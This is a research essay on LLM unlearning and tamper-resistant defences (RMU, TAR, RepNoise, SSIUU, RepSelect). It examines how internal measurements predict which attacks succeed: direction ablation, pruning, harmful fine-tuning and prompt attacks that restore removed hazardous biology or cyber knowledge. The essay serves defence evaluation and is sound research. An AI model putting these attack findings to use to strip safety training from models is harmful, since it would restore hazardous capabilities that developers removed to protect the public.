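Researchers often look inside a defended model only after someone has broken it, when it is easy to find an explanation that fits. They can test a finding about the weights, activations or training loss more strictly by using it to predict which kind of attack will succeed. Five findings about unlearning and tamper-resistant training lead to such predictions.

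| Internal finding | Prediction | Made before or after the attack? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence suppresses answers along one direction | Removing the direction restores them without retraining | Before, because the loss or the weight change gives the direction | Largely right: ablation fully reversed RMU's effect on biology and LUNAR's edit |
| The change affects few weights, or only late layers | A small edit or a little training undoes it | Mostly after | Mixed: pruning undid much of RMU, but deleting well-chosen weights can withstand retraining |
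| The defended weights are close to the original ones | Fine-tuning soon restores the knowledge | After at first, then before, when researchers built defences on it | Right for image classifiers, weak for language models |
| Training protects only against a bounded or simulated attack | A longer or stronger attack gets through | Before | Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but one defence kept it low on one model |
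| The model never had the data | Harmless training restores nothing, and relearning is slow | Before | The first half held; the second depends on the attack |

### One direction, few weights, short distances

The prediction about a single direction is the most specific and has held up best. *Beyond Forgetting* tested it on RMU-style models trained to push activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, or towards one associated with truthfulness, sentiment or refusal. Removing a direction from the weights often brought accuracy close to its original level, whichever direction the defence used, and so did pruning and fine-tuning. The logit lens did not reveal the answers, just as it had not for the released RMU model.

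Fine-tuning on unrelated text also failed in those tests, whereas fine-tuning on mathematics problems had restored most of another RMU model's lost accuracy. So a removable direction is a good sign that ablation will work, but a tester can't use it to predict which training data will work.

Counting the changed weights is less useful. In the three-weight network, a defence can block both answers by setting $g$ to zero, or erase one by setting $w_1$ to zero. Each defence changes a single weight, but an attacker can undo only the first without supplying an answer. Finding that only the late layers changed is more informative, because the earlier layers then still compute what they did before. When Rosati and colleagues let RepNoise change only the later layers, it failed against all three attacks they tried.

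Distance from the original weights predicted recovery well in the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues studied. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested this on language models that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models farther from the original always recovered less. Without the models made by the paper's own method, the correlation was only −0.10.

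They argue that it matters more which weights a defence moves. Suppose a weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies an input $x_j$ and adds the result to an output $y_i$. The slope of the loss is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = x_j\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i},$$

so training on text for which $x_j$ is zero can't change the weight. If $x_j$ is large on virology and zero on everything else, even a small edit to that weight will survive any amount of training on other subjects. A large edit to a weight that ordinary text uses all the time may not last.

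The FRAG score measures how closely the weight change follows the weights that matter more on the forget set, minus how closely it follows those that matter more on the retain set. Higher scores went with less recovery, with a correlation of −0.78, or −0.74 when the paper's own method is excluded. The attacker in this test also trained on forget-set data, which weakens the argument about zero inputs, so the correlation is stronger than the theory gives reason to expect.

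Most of FRAG's success comes from distinguishing defences that use gradient training from those that delete weights. On TOFU, the gradient-trained defences had average scores between 0.000 and 0.007, while the weight-deleting ones scored at least 0.39. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks the trained defences, which developers mostly use, only coarsely.

They also used the idea to build a defence that deletes weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, deletion lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was 41.7% after later training on retain-set data. The same training raised an RMU model's accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%. But deletion also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, so some of the lost cybersecurity accuracy may come from general damage to the model.

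### Defences fitted to a limited attacker

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) derived a prediction from the training losses of 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning, then tested it. They found that the losses follow four templates, with KT-IPA's loss combining two of them.

| Template | What the training aims for | Examples | Number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded disturbance | The model still refuses after any small change to its weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | 3 |
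| Information removal | Activations on harmful text hold nothing an attacker can build on | RepNoise | 0 |
| Simulated attack | The model behaves as intended after a short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | 2 |
| Coupling | Learning harmful answers damages general ability | SEAM, SDD | 1 |

Each template contains a finite model of the attacker. For a bounded disturbance, training minimises

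$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model is both safe and useful, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the developer has planned for. Suppose $\Delta$ contains every weight change up to length 1, and an attack moves the weights 0.01 per step in a constant direction. After 100 steps the attack leaves the protected region. Doubling the region's radius buys the developer only another 100 steps, and the attacker decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that resistance would wear off as an attack continued.

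They applied six of the defences to four chat models, then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful answers for three passes through the data, once at each of three update sizes. That made 72 runs, plus 12 on undefended models. They measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and general ability on 600 questions, at 21 points in each run.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 with the largest updates, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528.

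The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr-7B, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. But that model was already weak, with a general ability of 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. CTRAP is designed to make harmful training ruin the model, but on Zephyr general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

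The rise in all 72 runs was easy to predict, because many of these models started near zero and any training that taught them anything harmful would have raised the score. The explanation for the rise is less certain than the rise itself. If an attack first had to move the weights out of a protected region, harmfulness should stay low for a while and then climb. In most defended runs, it climbed during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The experiments measured harmfulness and ability, but not how far the weights had moved, so they can't show whether leaving the region caused the rise. Each run also used only one random seed.

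Hossain and colleagues ran a sharper test of the same idea by tuning two defences to resist a deliberately weak attack, then trying both that attack and a full-strength one. Tuning helped against the weak attack. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster, which trains against a single simulated step. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. The defences worked against roughly the attacks the developers had planned for, which also fits the earlier finding that TAR's protection lasted longer when Tamirisa and colleagues simulated longer attacks.

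### Models that never had the data

The firmest prediction is that harmless training won't restore facts that were filtered out of a model's training data, because the harmless text doesn't contain them either. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues supported this. Predictions about how fast a model relearns have been less accurate, because rescaling a filtered model's weights can make it learn faster without adding information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* concludes that measuring the information in a released model can't guarantee tamper resistance, because a guarantee must also limit how an attack's training can proceed.

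It is also hard to confirm that the data was absent. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has not worked for some narrower scientific topics, and that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much they filtered, so outsiders can't easily tell whether such a failure is evidence against the prediction or only means that the filter missed some of the data.

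### Does one attack predict another?

If internal findings are imperfect guides, a tester might learn more from attacks that have already been tried. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, saved eight versions from different points in each training run, and added a released TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They tried 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it.

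The 11 attacks overlapped a great deal. In a table of how many points each attack restored in each model, three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses of equal importance, three patterns would have accounted for about 27%.

Part of the overlap could arise because a version saved early in unlearning has lost few points, so no attack can restore many. This alone makes the results of different attacks look similar. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had unlearned well, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

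For each method, the researchers also reported the version that best combined unlearning with general ability. The original model scored 70% on the biology questions and 0.78 on a test of conversation.

| Defence | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
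| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning on biology papers restored at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models, so a model that withstands this fine-tuning will probably withstand prompts too. But a model that withstands prompts may not withstand tampering. With RepNoise, prompts restored only one point, while tampering restored 36. With RMU, prompts restored more (8 points) but tampering restored less (31).

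Milder tampering was a better predictor of prompt attacks' success, which correlated with the results of pruning, disturbing activations and fine-tuning on harmless text. The team checked this on more prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which most of the team had no access to. The correlations were weaker for these attacks, although those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning held up. Fine-tuning on biology was at least as effective as the institute's attacks in 60 models.

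Including tampering attacks modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. Predictions based on four other prompt attacks reached a correlation of 0.77. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised it to 0.83, which increased the variation explained from 59% to 69%. There were also far fewer than 65 independent cases, because all 65 models came from the same original and versions of one method resemble each other.

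*REBEL* (2026) found a case in which relearning under fine-tuning did not predict vulnerability to prompts. On WMDP, models treated with NPO and SimNPO relearned at similar rates, but an automated search for revealing prompts succeeded 60% of the time against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU, where standard measures of forgetting were also similar, the search succeeded less often against NPO (36%) than against SimNPO (60%). *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that defences aimed at fine-tuning have also failed against changes that need no training.

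### Building defences on a diagnosis

An explanation of why a defence fails gains credibility if fixing the supposed cause produces a better defence. *Erase or Hide?* proposes that unlearning usually leaves the neurons that support an answer alone and strengthens others that oppose it. To measure this, the study estimates a neuron's contribution to the probability $P$ of an answer as

$$A = h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h},$$

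where $h$ is the neuron's activation. Suppose one neuron contributes $+0.6$ to an answer. Erasing the fact would bring that down to zero. Hiding it would leave the $+0.6$ in place and give another neuron a contribution of $-0.6$.

The researchers used several standard methods to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities. Contributions opposing the right answer generally grew much more than those supporting it shrank, and with gradient difference the supporting ones fell only in the last layers. The logit lens also suggested that the facts were still there. At layers 18 to 27 of the gradient difference model, it ranked the right answer above a wrong one only about 20% of the time, so choosing the lower-ranked answer would have been right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

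If the supporting neurons are intact, retraining on a few facts should bring back others. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, accuracy on the rest rose from zero to 68% with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU, 48% with gradient difference, 32% with DPO and 18% with NPO. The baseline of zero is misleading because the researchers kept only questions that the unlearned model got wrong. Each question had three options, so a model that guessed afresh would score 33%. By that standard, only the first three results are clear recoveries. Training on ordinary instructions gave 14% to 33% across the five methods, which is no evidence of recovery.

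Their remedy, SSIUU, penalizes growth in opposing contributions during unlearning, so that training has to weaken the supporting ones. After the same retraining on a tenth of the facts, the Llama model scored 15% with SSIUU, only slightly lower than with NPO. The advantage was larger on a Qwen model, which scored 5% with SSIUU and 23% with the next best method. On TOFU, SSIUU again did best when the retraining used forgotten facts, but had no advantage when the retraining used ordinary instructions.

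In the three-weight network, setting $g$ to zero makes the activation $a_1$ zero, so its estimated contribution falls from positive to zero and no opposing contribution appears. The measure would count this as erasure, although $w_1$ still holds the answer. SSIUU therefore discourages hiding a fact with an opposing contribution, but training could still hide it by setting an activation to zero.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) starts from the directions along which activations on the forget set vary most. In biology text, these directions mostly represent common words and broad topics, such as viruses, that also appear in ordinary text. Details found only in the hazardous material lie along directions with less variation. In a simulated fine-tuning attack, 34% of the weight change within the analysed directions fell along the 50 most variable ones. Four existing unlearning methods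 made 33% to 41% of their changes along those 50. An attacker's ordinary training would therefore tend to overwrite what those methods had done.

RepSelect weakens the part of each unlearning update that lies along the most variable directions. If direction $i$ has strength $\lambda_i$ and the weakest direction considered has strength $\lambda_{\min}$, the method multiplies the part along direction $i$ by

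$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}.$$

If two directions have strengths of 10 and 1, a component of 5 along the stronger direction shrinks to 0.5, while a component of 5 along the weaker one stays at 5. Only about 6% of RepSelect's weight change fell along the top 50 directions.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five forget sets, covering hazardous knowledge, facts about real people, abusive answers and sycophancy. They then fine-tuned each model on related material that didn't overlap with the test. In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered the probability of the forgotten answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

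Those ratios need careful reading, because a ratio can be large simply because it divides by a very small effect. Training with each method had to stop once the model's predictions on ordinary text had changed by a small fixed amount, and by then NPO and RMU had produced hardly any unlearning on Llama's biology test. For abusive answers, the absolute effect was a modest 13% reduction in the probability of each token. The researchers point out that over 50 tokens this leaves about 0.1% of the original probability, but that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can word an abusive answer in many other ways.

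The researchers also tested an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and concentrates on the less variable directions. On Llama's biology test, this raised the average answer probability from 0.017 to 0.023, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.033. They conclude that knowing the defence gives no advantage. That goes too far, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use ordinary fine-tuning, and the experiment rules out only one idea for a better attack. Another might work. The researchers had also tuned all the methods, including their own, against the same fine-tuning attack used in the main comparison, so the result could partly be another case of a defence fitted to its test.

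Xiao and colleagues, who had reached a similar diagnosis, tried a different adapted attack. They trained the defended model to reproduce the original model's activations on some of the forgotten facts, then tested it on others. A model treated with gradient ascent returned almost to its original accuracy, while their own method resisted the attack best. The attack requires the original model, and anyone who has that has no reason to attack the defended one, but it is a useful test of whether the old activations are easy to rebuild.

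### Do internal measures add anything to running the attacks?

Testing a model thoroughly against attacks takes a lot of compute. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 configurations for each of nine attacks on 21 models, or about 7,560 runs. They needed several kinds of attack because the kind of fine-tuning that was usually the most damaging ranked first in only 14 of the models. An internal measure may need only a few passes over some text. But a crude attack also takes little compute. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, 16 training steps were enough to undo most of the defences, so an internal measure has to do more than identify weak defences early.

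*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* scores how much unlearning has changed a model's internal structure on the forgotten subject and on general text. Across 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, those with larger changes on the forgotten subject recovered more (rank correlation 0.65). The way the study measured recovery helps explain this, because it counted points regained, and versions that unlearning had barely changed had nothing to regain. The score for general text is more useful, since it identified models that resisted relearning only because they had collapsed. A test of general ability, such as MMLU, would probably identify most of those too.

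A more careful attempt comes from Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. Because unlearning can shift activations into a form that the logit lens misreads, they used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026 for studying ordinary models. It first multiplies the activations by a matrix $J$ that approximates what the remaining layers would do to them on average. For questions that a model no longer answers, they check whether a forgotten author's name appears among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the middle and later layers. The final score is

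$$\frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retrained}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of questions on which a name appears. If the shares are 45% for the defended model, 60% for the original and 10% for a model trained without those authors, the score is $35/50 = 0.7$.

Of 398 published models that had unlearned part of TOFU, 85% revealed names more often than the retrained model did. The median score was 0.88 for RMU and zero for NPO. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned some of the models on a subset of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They did the same with the retrained model as a control. Models that had scored higher before fine-tuning recovered more quickly and more fully. But within a model, the scores didn't predict which facts would come back, so an auditor could use them to compare two defended models but not to certify that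 a particular fact was gone.

Replacing attacks with an internal score would be justified only if the score predicted the result of a long attack better than a short trial attack does. Chen and colleagues compared FRAG with weight distance, which is much easier to beat than a short attack. The case for internal measures is stronger when an attack fails, because the failure alone doesn't show whether the cause was missing knowledge, unstable training, a collapsed model or a poor choice of attack. For example, Qi and colleagues found a way to bypass TAR after noticing that the gradients were extremely large at the start of their failed attacks.

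The same measures become unreliable once developers train against them. When Song and colleagues added their score to the unlearning loss, the score fell but the models recovered more of the knowledge after fine-tuning, because training had hidden it from the lens. SSIUU and RepSelect also build an internal diagnosis into their training. Finding low opposing contributions in an SSIUU model, or a weight change that avoids the most variable directions in a RepSelect model, therefore shows only that training made the intended internal change. Showing that the knowledge is harder to recover requires attacks that were not used to design the method.
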